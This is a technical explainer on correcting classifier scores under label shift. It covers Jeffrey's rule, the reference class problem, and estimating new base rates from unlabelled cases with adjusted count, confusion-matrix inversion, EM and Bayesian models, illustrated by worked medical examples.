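An X-ray is evidence about one patient, so the operator updates that patient's probability by conditioning (considering only the cases that share the evidence) and keeps the same beliefs about the population. News that the base rate has dropped to 1% changes those beliefs. *Jeffrey's rule of conditioning generalized to belief functions* (2013) calls applying general knowledge to a case "focusing" and changing that knowledge "revision".

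The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule in 1965 that suits such revisions. Divide the possibilities into cells E1 to En that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Experience gives the cells new probabilities q1 to qn. The new probability of any event A is then

new P(A) = P(A | E1) × q1 + … + P(A | En) × qn

Jeffrey's rule assumes rigidity, meaning that the probability of any event given a cell does not change. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020) explains that the rule gives the only distribution that meets this condition and has the new cell probabilities. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one cell gets probability 1.

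Prior correction matches the rule part by part:

| Jeffrey's rule | Prior correction |
|---|---|
| Old probabilities for all events | The mix of inputs and classes at the old base rate |
| Cells that do not overlap and leave nothing out | The classes |
| New probabilities for the cells | The new base rates |
| Rigidity: P(A given a cell) stays fixed | Label shift: p(x given y) stays fixed |
| New probability of A | The new share of cases with a given input or flag |

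The table from Jeffrey's rule describes a revised population, but the operator wants to know about one patient, so one more step is needed. In the running example, with the base rate revised to 1%, flagged positives make up 0.9% of all cases (0.01 × 0.90) and flagged negatives make up 4.95% (0.99 × 0.05). Conditioning on the flag then gives 0.9 ÷ 5.85, or 15%, the precision found earlier. Prior correction is therefore a revision by Jeffrey's rule followed by ordinary conditioning.

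A new base rate replaces the old one, so the operator has to divide the old odds out of the score before multiplying in the new ones. Treating the new rate as one more piece of evidence would leave the old odds in the score. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) compares Jeffrey's rule with a rule of Judea Pearl's that multiplies new information into the old probabilities. The two rules agree when the evidence is certain, but not in general. Suppose a health agency announces that the base rate is 10%, as the operator already believed. Under Jeffrey's rule, the score stays at 0.70. Multiplying in odds of 1 to 9 a second time would lower it to 0.21. Multiplication would be right if the new information came from an independent test on the same patient.

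Jeffrey's rule does not determine which cells to use. If the cells are the inputs instead of the classes, rigidity means that the probability of each class given the input stays fixed, which is covariate shift. The dispute over whether to rescale scores is therefore about whether the new information concerns the classes or the inputs. Updating over inputs is also useful under label shift, as a step in expectation-maximisation, an algorithm for estimating base rates from unlabelled cases. Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, use facts about that algorithm to prove that a Jeffrey update brings predictions closer to observations.

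The way new rates are reported can also make the correction wrong. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) shows that the conditions for Jeffrey's rule to match a full model, one that includes how the observation came about, are even stricter than those for ordinary conditioning. If a health agency issues new rates only when a severe strain is spreading, for example, the announcement also carries information about symptoms, so rigidity fails. According to the paper, the rule can be realistic when all observations concern the same cells. Routine weekly counts of the same diseases come closer to this than emergency bulletins do.

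### A case where rigidity fails

*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes a disease whose frequency changes differently in different age groups, while its symptoms at a given age stay the same. The following numbers, made up to fit the running example, show how this affects prior correction.

Half of a clinic's patients are young and half are old. The disease affects 2% of the young and 18% of the old, so the overall base rate is 10%. The classifier catches 95% of old patients with the disease but only 45% of young ones, whose symptoms are milder. Specificity is 0.95 in both groups. Overall sensitivity is 0.90, as before, because nine in ten patients with the disease are old.

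Then the pattern reverses, and the disease affects 18% of the young and 2% of the old. The overall base rate is still 10%, so prior correction changes nothing. Yet sensitivity has fallen to 0.50, because most of the ill are now young. Precision drops from 67% to 53%, and it hides larger errors:

| Flagged patient | Chance of disease before | Chance of disease after |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 16% | 66% |
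| Old | 81% | 28% |

Rigidity fails for the two classes because a typical ill patient now looks different, but it holds for the four cells formed by class and age because ill young patients look the same as before. Applying Jeffrey's rule to the four cells gives every figure in the table. This requires the new base rate for each age group and a test-set estimate of the classifier's sensitivity in each. If only 10 of the 100 positives in a test set are young, the estimate of 45% is very rough.

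A finer division helps only if the operator knows which feature to divide by. No division of the old cases would restore rigidity in Stucchio's example of a new disease strain with somewhat different symptoms, because the old data contain no patients with that strain.

### Which population supplies the new base rate

Each case belongs to many populations, and the base rate may differ between them. A patient at a clinic is also a resident of a district, a member of an age group and one of this week's visitors, and the disease may be more common in some of these groups than in others. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which group's rate to use the reference class problem.

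Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the reference class problem with an example from legal philosophy. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, 10 paid. Ten of the 1,000 are former Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three are Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout there. The share who did not pay is 99% among everyone present, 10% among the Scouts and 33% among the Canadians. The problem is to determine the probability that Alfred did not pay.

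(Taken literally, the counts give the answer. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers unless one person is in both groups, only ten people paid, and Alfred is the only person in both, so he paid. With twenty payers the puzzle would be real.)

The choice of group for the base rate can matter more than the classifier. Suppose a detector for people who did not pay is as good as the running example. With the base rate for everyone present, the probability that Alfred did not pay is 99.9% if the detector flags him and 91% if it does not. The probabilities are 67% and 1% with the base rate for the Scouts, and 90% and 5% with the base rate for the Canadians.

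Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Alfred's narrowest class contains only Alfred, and neither of the next two contains the other. Wesley Salmon asked for a homogeneous class, one that cannot be divided into parts with different rates, but finite data cannot establish that a class is homogeneous. It is natural to let all the relevant evidence determine the class, but Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, considers this circular because deciding what is relevant already requires probabilities.

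A more practical method, proposed by Edward Cheng in 2009 and described in a University of Kent blog post, treats each choice of classes as a statistical model. It compares the models by a standard criterion, such as Akaike's, which rewards fit and penalizes each extra rate the model has to estimate. Suppose a clinic has 100 young patients with 2 cases of a disease and 100 old patients with 18. Akaike's criterion is 132 for one shared rate and 118 for two separate rates, and lower is better, so the clinic should use two. If the groups had 9 and 11 cases instead, the figures would be 132 and 134, and one rate would be enough. This method helps keep an analyst from splitting patients because of noise, but it can compare only the divisions that somebody thought to try.

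Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem has no solution for a single person, but they argue that it shrinks when a model makes many predictions. If two models often disagree, the cases where one predicts higher than the other form a reference class, and comparing both models with the true outcomes there will show that at least one is wrong. Each correction lowers the corrected model's Brier score, so the corrections must eventually end. They estimate that at most 34,000 labelled cases and about 800 rounds of correction would bring two fairly good models to within 0.05 of each other on 95% of cases. However, those labelled cases must come from the population in which the models will operate, and an operator does not have them when the base rate has just shifted.

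Calling the probability a degree of belief instead of a frequency doesn't help either. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that someone forming a belief about one patient still has to decide which objective facts should constrain it.

An operator's reference class should be the population the classifier will be used on, subdivided only where rates differ and there is enough data to estimate them. Heiser and colleagues give two examples of where a rate might come from. A country may have records of how common each subtype of a disease is but no diagnostic measurements to train a model on. A bank may have too few frauds on a new type of card to train a detector but enough to estimate how common fraud is. The rate must still come from a matching population. The CDC's weekly flu figure, for example, is probably much too high for pharmacy customers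 as a whole.

Even a rough estimate of the new base rate can improve the score a lot. If the true base rate is 1%, the score of 0.70 should become 0.175. An operator who uses 2% gets 0.30, and one who uses 0.5% gets about 0.10, both much closer to 0.175 than 0.70 is. The correction makes the score worse only if the estimate is further from the true base rate, in log odds, than the old base rate is.

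Leaving the scores alone still means choosing a reference class, because it is equivalent to prior correction with the new base rate set to the frequency in the developers' data. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) describes how a classifier trained where a disease was rarer will underestimate the share of ill people in the new data. A rate of 50% is no more neutral. Elkan suggests training at 50% when the future rate is unknown, but only so that the operator can correct the scores later.

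Outside statistics may describe the wrong population or arrive too late. The deployment data avoid both problems because they are the cases being classified, but they have no labels.

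## Estimating the new base rate from unlabelled cases

Even without labels, an operator can count how many deployment cases the classifier flags. The test set shows how often the classifier flags positives and how often it flags negatives. Under label shift, those two rates still hold in deployment, so the operator can combine them with the count to estimate the new base rate.

### Working back from the share of flagged cases

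Every flag is either a positive that the classifier caught or a negative that it flagged by mistake. By the law of total probability, the share of cases flagged is the sum of the two kinds:

share flagged = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Se and Sp come from the test set, so only the new base rate π is unknown. Solving for it gives

π = (share flagged − (1 − Sp)) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator subtracts the share of cases that would be flagged even if none were positive, which is 5% in the running example. The denominator is the difference between the chance of flagging a positive case, 90%, and the chance of flagging a negative one, 5%, or 0.85. When the classifier flags 585 of 10,000 cases, the estimated base rate is (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, which is 1%. Using the share of flagged cases as the base rate would give 5.85% instead.

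Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and machine-learning papers often call it adjusted count. *Fisher Consistency for Prior Probability Shift* (Tasche, 2017) traces it back to the 1960s. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

The formula can give impossible answers. If the classifier had flagged only 450 of the 10,000 cases, the estimate would be −0.6%. Tasche lists three possible reasons for such a result: the shift is not a label shift, the test set's error rates are inaccurate, or the classifier learned from too little data. In the running example, the second reason alone is enough, because the error rates come from a small test set.

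### Most of the error comes from the test set

The estimate depends on three measured shares, and each has its own sampling error. If the samples are independent, the approximate variance of the estimate is

[f(1 − f) ÷ n + π² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ P + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ N] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

where f is the share flagged among n unlabelled cases, and P and N are the numbers of positives and negatives in the test set. Chen and colleagues derive the equivalent formula for labelled cases drawn from the deployment population. The test set in the running example has ten times that population's share of positives, so the version here uses its actual counts.

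| Source of error | Standard error from this source alone | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 unlabelled cases | 0.28 points | 10% |
| 100 test-set positives | 0.04 points | 0.2% |
| 900 test-set negatives | 0.85 points | 90% |
| All three together | 0.89 points | 100% |

The standard error is about 0.9 percentage points on an estimate of 1%, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.7% to 2.7%. Even with unlimited unlabelled cases, the standard error would still be about 0.85 points, because nearly all of it comes from estimating the specificity on 900 negatives. If the true specificity is 0.94 instead of 0.95, false alarms alone should produce more than the 585 flags observed, and the formula gives a base rate of −0.2%. If it is 0.96, the formula gives 2.2%.

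Prior updating therefore still depends on the held-out test set. An operator who wanted a standard error of 0.2 points would need roughly 17,000 labelled negatives, however many unlabelled cases came in. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* presents a Bayesian method that gives a posterior distribution for the base rate, including the uncertainty from both the labelled and unlabelled sets. It reports that the method's advantage over others grows with the size of the labelled set relative to the unlabelled one.

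The imprecision in the base-rate estimate carries over to individual scores. The earlier score of 0.70 should become 0.175, but it becomes about 0.02 if the estimate is one standard error too low and about 0.29 if it is one standard error too high. A doctor would treat a 2% risk quite differently from a 29% risk.

The same test set gives a smaller relative error when positives are more common. At a true base rate of 10%, the standard error is again about 0.9 points, or a tenth of the base rate. At 30% it rises to 1.3 points, and most of the error then comes from the 100 positives.

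The base rate can also be estimated at a different threshold from the one used to flag cases. Suppose a stricter threshold has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.995. It would miss four in ten positives, so it would be poor at finding patients, but the standard error of the estimated base rate would fall to about 0.4 points.

### Several classes: inverting the confusion matrix

With more than two classes, there is one equation for each predicted class. Take the clinic whose patients have colds, flu or pneumonia, and suppose the test set gave these rates:

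| True class | Predicted cold | Predicted flu | Predicted pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Flu | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Pneumonia | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

During the outbreak, the classifier predicts a cold for 37% of patients, flu for 48.5% and pneumonia for 14.5%. The 37% must equal 0.80 × the new rate of colds + 0.20 × the new rate of flu + 0.10 × the new rate of pneumonia, and the other two columns give two more equations. The only solution is 30% colds, 60% flu and 10% pneumonia. The operator solves the three equations together by multiplying the predicted shares by the inverse of the confusion matrix.

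Lipton and colleagues call their form of this method black-box shift estimation, because it uses only the classifier's outputs and works even if the scores are badly calibrated. They solve for the ratio of each class's new base rate to its old one:

ratios = C⁻¹ × predicted shares in deployment

Each entry of C is the share of all test cases with a given true class and a given prediction. For the running example, the equations are 0.09a + 0.045b = 0.0585 and 0.01a + 0.855b = 0.9415, where a is the ratio for positives and b the ratio for negatives. The solution is a = 0.1 and b = 1.1, which are the weights used earlier to shift the test set to a base rate of 1%. Prior correction multiplies the scores by these same ratios. A "soft" version averages the scores for each class instead of counting predictions.

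Impossible estimates are a bigger problem when there are many classes. Sipka and colleagues give a two-class example in which a classifier is right 80% of the time on each class and happens to predict the first class for every case in a sample. Inverting the confusion matrix then gives base rates of 133% and −33%. Lipton and colleagues set negative estimates to zero. Sipka and colleagues instead choose the base rates that make the observed predictions most likely, considering only rates that are non-negative and add up to 1.

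One test used a version of the ImageNet photo collection in which some classes were much rarer than others in training, but all were equally common in testing. The uncorrected classifier was right on 34.3% of test images. Correcting its scores with base rates from plain matrix inversion reduced that to 19.0%. Base rates from the constrained search gave 33.6%, or 35.9% when the search used averaged scores, while the true base rates gave 37.3%. An operator with hundreds of classes should therefore avoid plain inversion, which can lower accuracy compared with leaving the scores alone.

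### Expectation-maximisation

A confusion matrix treats a score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 as the same prediction. Expectation-maximisation, or EM, uses the scores themselves. Saerens and colleagues published the procedure for this problem in 2002, and Tasche points out that Peters and Coberly had studied the same algorithm in 1976. It has four steps:

1. Start with the old base rates as the current estimate.
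2. Correct every deployment score from the old base rates to the current estimate, using prior correction.
3. Average the corrected scores for each class. The averages become the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

The previous section used the average of the corrected scores as a check, since it should equal the new base rate. EM searches for the base rate at which the two are equal.

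Suppose a classifier calibrated at a base rate of 50% gives five deployment cases scores of 0.90, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The first iteration corrects from 50% to 50%, which leaves the scores unchanged, and they average 0.34. The second iteration corrects the original scores from 50% to 34%. The new prior odds are 34 to 66, or 0.515, so the correction multiplies the odds of each score by 0.515. The score of 0.90 has odds of 9, which fall to 4.64, giving a corrected score of 0.82.

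| Original score | Iteration 1 (at 50%) | Iteration 2 (at 34%) | After convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.176 |

A third iteration gives 22%, and the estimate settles at 17.6% after about ten. Stopping after the first average would leave the estimate too close to 50%, because the original scores still reflect the old base rate.

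The result is a maximum-likelihood estimate, the base rate under which the observed inputs are most probable. Under label shift, a case's input occurs with probability q × p(x|positive) + (1 − q) × p(x|negative) when the base rate is q. As in prior correction, Bayes' rule replaces the two probabilities with the score s and the old base rate b. Apart from a factor that does not depend on q, the probability becomes

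q × s ÷ b + (1 − q) × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − b)

The likelihood is the product of this over all cases. For the five scores, the likelihood relative to its value at a base rate of 50% is 1.49 at 34%, 1.67 at 26% and 1.74 at 17.6%, so each iteration improves the fit. The differences are small, as expected with only five cases, and 26% fits nearly as well as 17.6%.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *EM with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, prove that the logarithm of this likelihood is concave in the base rates, so it has no lower peaks where EM could get stuck.

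The maximum-likelihood estimate of the base rate can be zero. Tasche shows that, with two classes, the estimate is strictly between 0% and 100% only if both the likelihood ratio and its inverse average more than 1 over the deployment cases. If the operator in the running example has only flags, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 18 and a missing flag one of about 0.105, so the average exceeds 1 only when the classifier flags more than 5% of cases. Below 5%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a negative number and maximum likelihood gives zero. The two methods give the same estimate when the classifier flags between 5% and 90% of cases, and differ again above 90%.

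### Why the scores must be calibrated

EM takes each score at face value, so errors in the scores become errors in the base rate. In 2020, Garg, Wu and colleagues, in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, worked through a simple case with two classes that were equally common in the old data and a classifier that gives only two different scores. Call its actual error rate e and the error rate that its scores imply c. In the new data, EM then overestimates the base rate π by

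(1 − 2π) × (e − c) ÷ (1 − 2c)

Suppose the scores are 0.95 and 0.05, but the classifier is wrong 16% of the time instead of the 5% those scores imply. If the true base rate has dropped to 10%, EM estimates about 20%. The error is proportional to both the size of the shift and the miscalibration. It is zero at the old base rate of 50%, so testing the method on data like the old data would not reveal the problem.

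Miscalibration can also make EM estimate a shift that hasn't happened. If the scores average 12% on held-out data in which 10% of cases are positive, EM with the old base rate set to 10% will move away from 10% even if nothing has changed. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, with enough data, EM stays at the old base rate only if that rate equals the average score. They recommend using the average score on held-out data as the old base rate, and interpreting EM's estimate as a ratio to that average.

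Later experiments gave conflicting results on this advice. Sipka and colleagues also did best in most cases with the average score, though they averaged over the training set. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, got better estimates from EM by counting the labels instead. When scores are well calibrated, the average score and the label frequency nearly agree, so the choice hardly matters.

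Garg and colleagues split the total error of EM into two parts. One part comes from the limited number of unlabelled cases and shrinks with the square root of that number. The other comes from miscalibration and shrinks only as the held-out set used for recalibration grows, down to whatever error the recalibration method cannot remove. Likewise, in the running example, unlimited unlabelled data still left a standard error of 0.85 points. An operator who switches from flags to scores still needs labelled cases, but uses them to estimate a calibration curve instead of two error rates.

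### Identifiability

Sometimes two different base rates would produce the same deployment data, and then no method can determine from those data which is correct. For example, a classifier that flags 10% of positives and 10% of negatives flags 10% of all cases whatever the base rate. The divisor in the Rogan–Gladen formula, Se + Sp − 1, is then zero, so the formula gives no estimate.

With several classes, the unlabelled cases may determine only some of the base rates. If the cough classifier gave patients with colds and patients with flu the same mix of predictions, the operator could still estimate the rate of pneumonia but could not distinguish 30% colds and 60% flu from 60% colds and 30% flu. Estimating every base rate requires a confusion matrix with full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the other rows. Garg and colleagues prove that EM with calibrated scores requires the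 same of the soft confusion matrix, so EM needs calibration in addition to the rank condition that matrix inversion needs.

A classifier's scores can be used to estimate the new base rate even when its flags can't. When positives are rare, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 may never flag anybody. Its sensitivity is then 0 and its specificity 1, so the number of flags is zero whatever the base rate. Its scores may still be higher for positives than for negatives, and both EM and the soft version of matrix inversion can use that difference.

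A matrix that barely meets the requirement is nearly as bad as one that fails it. If the classifier in the running example had a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.80, the divisor would be 0.10 and the estimate's standard error would be about 14 percentage points.

### Fisher consistency, and a method that fails it

A method may not find the base rate even when the data determine it. Tasche proposes Fisher consistency as a minimum standard, meaning that a method must give exactly the right answer when applied to the whole population instead of a sample. Collecting more data will not fix a method that fails this standard. Tasche proves that adjusted count and EM meet it under label shift.

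A third method, CDE-Iterate, fails. It takes the share of cases flagged as positive as the new base rate, adjusts the threshold to match, and repeats. It resembles EM, but it counts yes-or-no decisions instead of averaging probabilities. Tasche tested all three methods on a case simple enough to calculate exactly. In that case, a single measurement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for positives and at 2 for negatives, and the old base rate is 50%.

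| True base rate | Adjusted count | EM | CDE-Iterate, first count | Second count | After convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 16.6% | 4.1% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 22.7% | 11.3% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 36.4% | 29.9% | 23.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

CDE-Iterate fails because the best threshold for sorting cases doesn't make the number of flags equal the number of positives. When positives are rare, a classifier that minimises errors flags only the clearest ones. In Tasche's example, with the threshold set correctly for a base rate of 1%, it flags about 0.15% of cases. CDE-Iterate would take 0.15% as the new base rate, raise the threshold again, and end with an estimate of zero. The second count is sometimes close to the truth, which Tasche thinks could explain why earlier studies found the method performed well.

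A method that passes the test can still give a poor estimate from a sample. In Tasche's simulation with 10,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled cases and a true base rate of 1%, adjusted count gave −0.1% and EM gave 0.7%. The test's guarantee also holds only under label shift. In another example, Tasche changed the bell curves so that each measurement's likelihood ratio became the square root of its old value. At a true base rate of 1%, adjusted count then gave 15.8% and EM 13.1%, even with the whole population as data.

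Tasche suggests a way to check the label shift assumption without labels. Under label shift, adjusted count should give roughly the same estimate with any classifier, or with any threshold on the same classifier. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error can explain, the assumption is probably wrong.

### What the experiments of 2020 found

For years after 2002, many researchers regarded EM as unsuitable for neural networks because the networks' scores were poorly calibrated, and nobody tested the newer matrix methods against it. Alexandari and colleagues compared them on data sets including CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten equally common classes. They drew new class proportions at random, resampled the test images to match, and measured the squared error in the estimated ratios of new to old base rates. The table shows the results for the strongest shift they tried,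 with 2,000 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled images.

| Method | Uncalibrated scores | Temperature scaling | Bias-corrected temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.0280 | 0.0306 | 0.0014 |
| Matrix inversion (soft) | 0.0084 | 0.0085 | 0.0082 |
| Regularised matrix inversion (soft) | 0.0073 | 0.0074 | 0.0072 |

Regularised inversion pulls the estimate towards "no shift" to keep it stable. Bias-corrected temperature scaling, described earlier, also adds a constant for each class. Since each class had an old base rate of about 10%, a squared error of 0.0280 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.7 percentage points in a base rate, and 0.0014 to about 0.4 points. Bias-corrected temperature scaling took EM from the worst method in the table to the best, while ordinary temperature scaling made it slightly worse. The matrix methods hardly changed.

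Alexandari and colleagues found a similar pattern on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) and retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. In one retina experiment, they lowered the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50%. With 1,500 images, correcting the scores with EM's estimate raised accuracy by 2.2 points without calibration and by 4.6 points with bias correction. Matrix inversion can be unstable. With only 500 retina images, the plain version that counts predictions had an average squared error of nearly 700, compared with 1.3 for uncalibrated EM.

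Garg and colleagues confirmed the ranking on artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, where EM with bias-corrected scores had a squared error 2 to 10 times lower than matrix inversion. When they gave maximum likelihood only the information in the confusion matrix, it did about as well as inversion. The advantage therefore comes from the detail in the scores that a confusion matrix discards, and the choice between solving equations and maximising a likelihood matters little. It would be hard to calibrate the scores in that much detail with the 100 positives in the running example's test set.

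### Newer comparisons

*Tweet Sentiment Quantification (2020)* tested many methods on tweets sorted into positive, neutral and negative. EM and the soft form of matrix inversion performed best, with small average errors in every class. The inversion methods also produced many outliers, possibly because their corrections become unstable in some samples. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors (2025)* summarizes earlier benchmarks and likewise reports that EM methods do better than matrix inversion when data are limited.

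Sipka and colleagues found that the 2020 recipe's bias-corrected calibration often made results worse for classifiers trained on data with many rare classes. In the ImageNet experiment described above, EM brought accuracy to 34.6% without calibration and 27.3% with it, compared with 34.3% when the scores were left alone. They suggest that the extra constant for each class may overfit the held-out set. EM worked slightly better than their own constrained search when there were few unlabelled cases. With extremely few, they advise against estimating base rates at all. Still, on a test set of only 2,072 plant photographs, EM improved a classifier for 10,000 species from 38.0% to 41.4%.

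Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and added a new method. It first counts the classifier's most confident predictions by class. It then takes the remaining cases in order of confidence, corrects each score using the count so far, and adds the most likely class to the count. On CIFAR-10, with the strongest shift and 2,500 labelled images, calibrating the scores with bias correction reduced the squared error from 0.0053 to 0.0047 for regularised inversion, from 0.0141 to 0.0032 for EM, and from 0.0126 to 0.0021 for the new method.

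These results don't yet justify replacing EM. The new method ends by counting the most likely class of each case, the step that made CDE-Iterate fail. The count is nearly right if, as Zhang and colleagues assume, the classifier is accurate and gives most cases a high score, but it would not be on Tasche's overlapping bell curves. When classes overlap, as the sick and the healthy usually do on an X-ray, an operator should prefer a Fisher-consistent method.

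Better estimates of the base rate also improved classification less than one might expect. Under the strongest shift, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose slightly, but average sensitivity across the classes fell by a wide margin. Under milder shifts, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Sensitivity falls when a correction makes the classifier less likely to predict rare classes, because it then misses more cases in those classes in exchange for fewer errors overall. If those misses are harmful, the operator should keep the corrected scores and change the threshold.

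In nearly all of this evidence, researchers created the shift by resampling labelled data in a way that guaranteed label shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift (2023)* notes that most evaluations of base-rate estimators have focused on label shift. The estimators also give a single base rate for each batch of cases, so one estimate for a whole flu season like the one described earlier could be wrong for nearly every week.

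## A probability distribution over a base rate that may still be moving

Adjusted count and EM each give the operator a single estimate of the base rate, which prior correction then uses in Bayes' rule for each patient as though it were exact. In the running example the estimate is 1%, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, but the corrected scores don't reflect that uncertainty.

Full Bayesian inference treats the base rate as unknown too. The operator starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each base rate is before the deployment data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each base rate is afterwards. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Sensitivity and specificity also have prior and posterior distributions, because the operator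 can only estimate them from a finite test set.

### A model built on counts

Ziegler and Czyż (2023), in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, built a model of this kind that needs only the classes a classifier predicts, without its scores. The journal version, Ziegler and Czyż (2024), adds more experiments. The model has three sets of unknowns:

- the base rates in the labelled population
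- the base rates in deployment
- the confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each prediction for each true class

It assumes that both populations have the same confusion matrix. This assumption is a little weaker than label shift, because the inputs within a class may change as long as the classifier's predictions for that class keep the same frequencies.

However many cases there are, the data reduce to a few counts. In the running example, they are the 100 positives and 900 negatives in the test set, the 90 and 45 of them that the classifier flagged, and the 585 flags among 10,000 deployment cases. Each set of counts follows a multinomial distribution, the version of the binomial for any number of outcomes:

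- labelled cases per class ~ Multinomial(number of labelled cases, old base rates)
- predictions within each true class ~ Multinomial(number of cases in that class, that row of the confusion matrix)
- predictions in deployment ~ Multinomial(number of unlabelled cases, expected share of each prediction)

The expected share of cases that receive a given predicted label is the sum, over the true classes, of each class's new base rate times the matching entry of the confusion matrix. With two classes, this is the equation behind adjusted count. Adjusted count solves it once, using the measured sensitivity and specificity, whereas the Bayesian model weights every combination of base rate, sensitivity and specificity by how well it fits all the counts.

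In practice, an algorithm called Markov chain Monte Carlo draws several thousand combinations in proportion to their posterior probability. In the running example, one draw might pair a base rate of 0.3% with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, and another might pair 2% with 4.1%. Both would produce about 585 flags. The spread of base rates across the draws is the posterior. No draw has a negative base rate, because the prior gives negative rates no probability.

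Ziegler and Czyż prove that the most probable values in the posterior approach the true ones as the data grow, under four conditions. The confusion matrix must be the same in both populations. It must have full rank and no zero entries. Every class must have a base rate above zero in both populations. The prior must be continuous and give some probability to every possible value. The theorem also requires both the labelled and unlabelled sets to grow, which matters a good deal in the running example because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labelled set.

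### How much the prior decides

Ziegler and Czyż recommend a weakly informative prior, such as a uniform prior over all possible base rates, when an operator knows nothing specific about the problem. In the running example, uniform priors on the base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate give a posterior for the base rate with a median of 1.1% and a 95% credible interval of about 0.1% to 2.6%. The standard-error interval in the previous section ran from −0.7% to 2.7%, so the main change is at the lower end.

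The posterior also lets an operator give a doctor a range for the corrected score. A score of 0.70 becomes 0.175 if the base rate is exactly 1%, and about 0.19 when averaged over the posterior, but the corrected score ranges from 0.02 to 0.36 across the credible interval.

An informative prior can narrow the range. A convenient choice is a Beta distribution, which expresses a belief about a proportion as an imagined count of positives and negatives. The Dirichlet distribution is the version for several classes. The table shows approximate posteriors for the same data under five priors.

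| Prior on the base rate | 95% range of the prior | Posterior median | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0% to 100% | 2.5% to 97.5% | 1.1% | 0.1% to 2.6% |
| Uniform in log odds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 | 0.01% to 8.5% | 0.2% | 0.01% to 2.0% |
| Worth 5 positives in 500 cases | 0.3% to 2.0% | 0.9% | 0.3% to 1.8% |
| Worth 15 positives in 500 cases | 1.7% to 4.7% | 2.2% | 1.3% to 3.1% |
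| Worth 100 positives in 1,000 cases | 8.2% to 11.9% | 5.4% | 4.5% to 6.3% |

The first two priors both look neutral, but their medians differ by a factor of five. A uniform prior on the base rate gives a 99% chance that more than 1% of patients are ill, which is an odd starting point for a rare disease. A prior that is uniform in log odds gives the ranges 0.01% to 0.1% and 0.1% to 1% equal weight. Base rates of 0.01% and 0.1% fit the flags about equally well, because they mean only about 1 and 10 positives among the 10,000 cases. Nearly all of the 585 flags would be false alarms either way, with a false-positive rate of about 5.8%. The median therefore depends heavily on the prior's lower bound, and raising that bound from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 moves the median from about 0.2% to about 0.6%.

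The third prior is one an operator might have after a small audit at a similar clinic. Ten thousand unlabelled deployment cases and a test set of 1,000 only narrow its range from 0.3–2.0% to 0.3–1.8%, so the posterior mostly reflects the audit. The fourth prior has the same weight but the wrong centre, and its posterior interval excludes the true rate of 1%.

The last prior uses the test set's own base rate at full weight, which assumes that the new population is probably like the old one. The posterior base rate is 5.4%, which lies between the prior and the data and is supported by neither. To fit a base rate that high to only 585 flags, the model estimates a false-positive rate of about 2.3%, less than half the rate measured on the test set. An operator can look for this kind of conflict by comparing the posterior sensitivity and specificity with the test-set values.

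Even unlimited unlabelled data would not overwhelm the prior here, because the specificity would remain uncertain. The credible interval under the uniform prior would still run from about 0.1% to 2.5%. The prior loses its influence only when the operator labels more negatives, uses a threshold with fewer false alarms, or labels some deployment cases. Until then, the weight of the prior should match the evidence behind it. For example, an audit of 500 patients at another hospital should count as fewer than 500 cases if that hospital sees different patients.

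### What the simulations found

The simulations in Ziegler and Czyż use 1,000 labelled and 500 unlabelled cases in five classes. The classes are equally common in the labelled data, but in the unlabelled data one class makes up 70% of cases and the other four 7.5% each. The simulated classifier is right 85% of the time on every class and spreads its mistakes evenly. The 2023 version compares the most probable values in the posterior with two forms of matrix inversion, using 100 simulated data sets for each setting. The 2024 version uses the posterior average instead, and 50 data sets.

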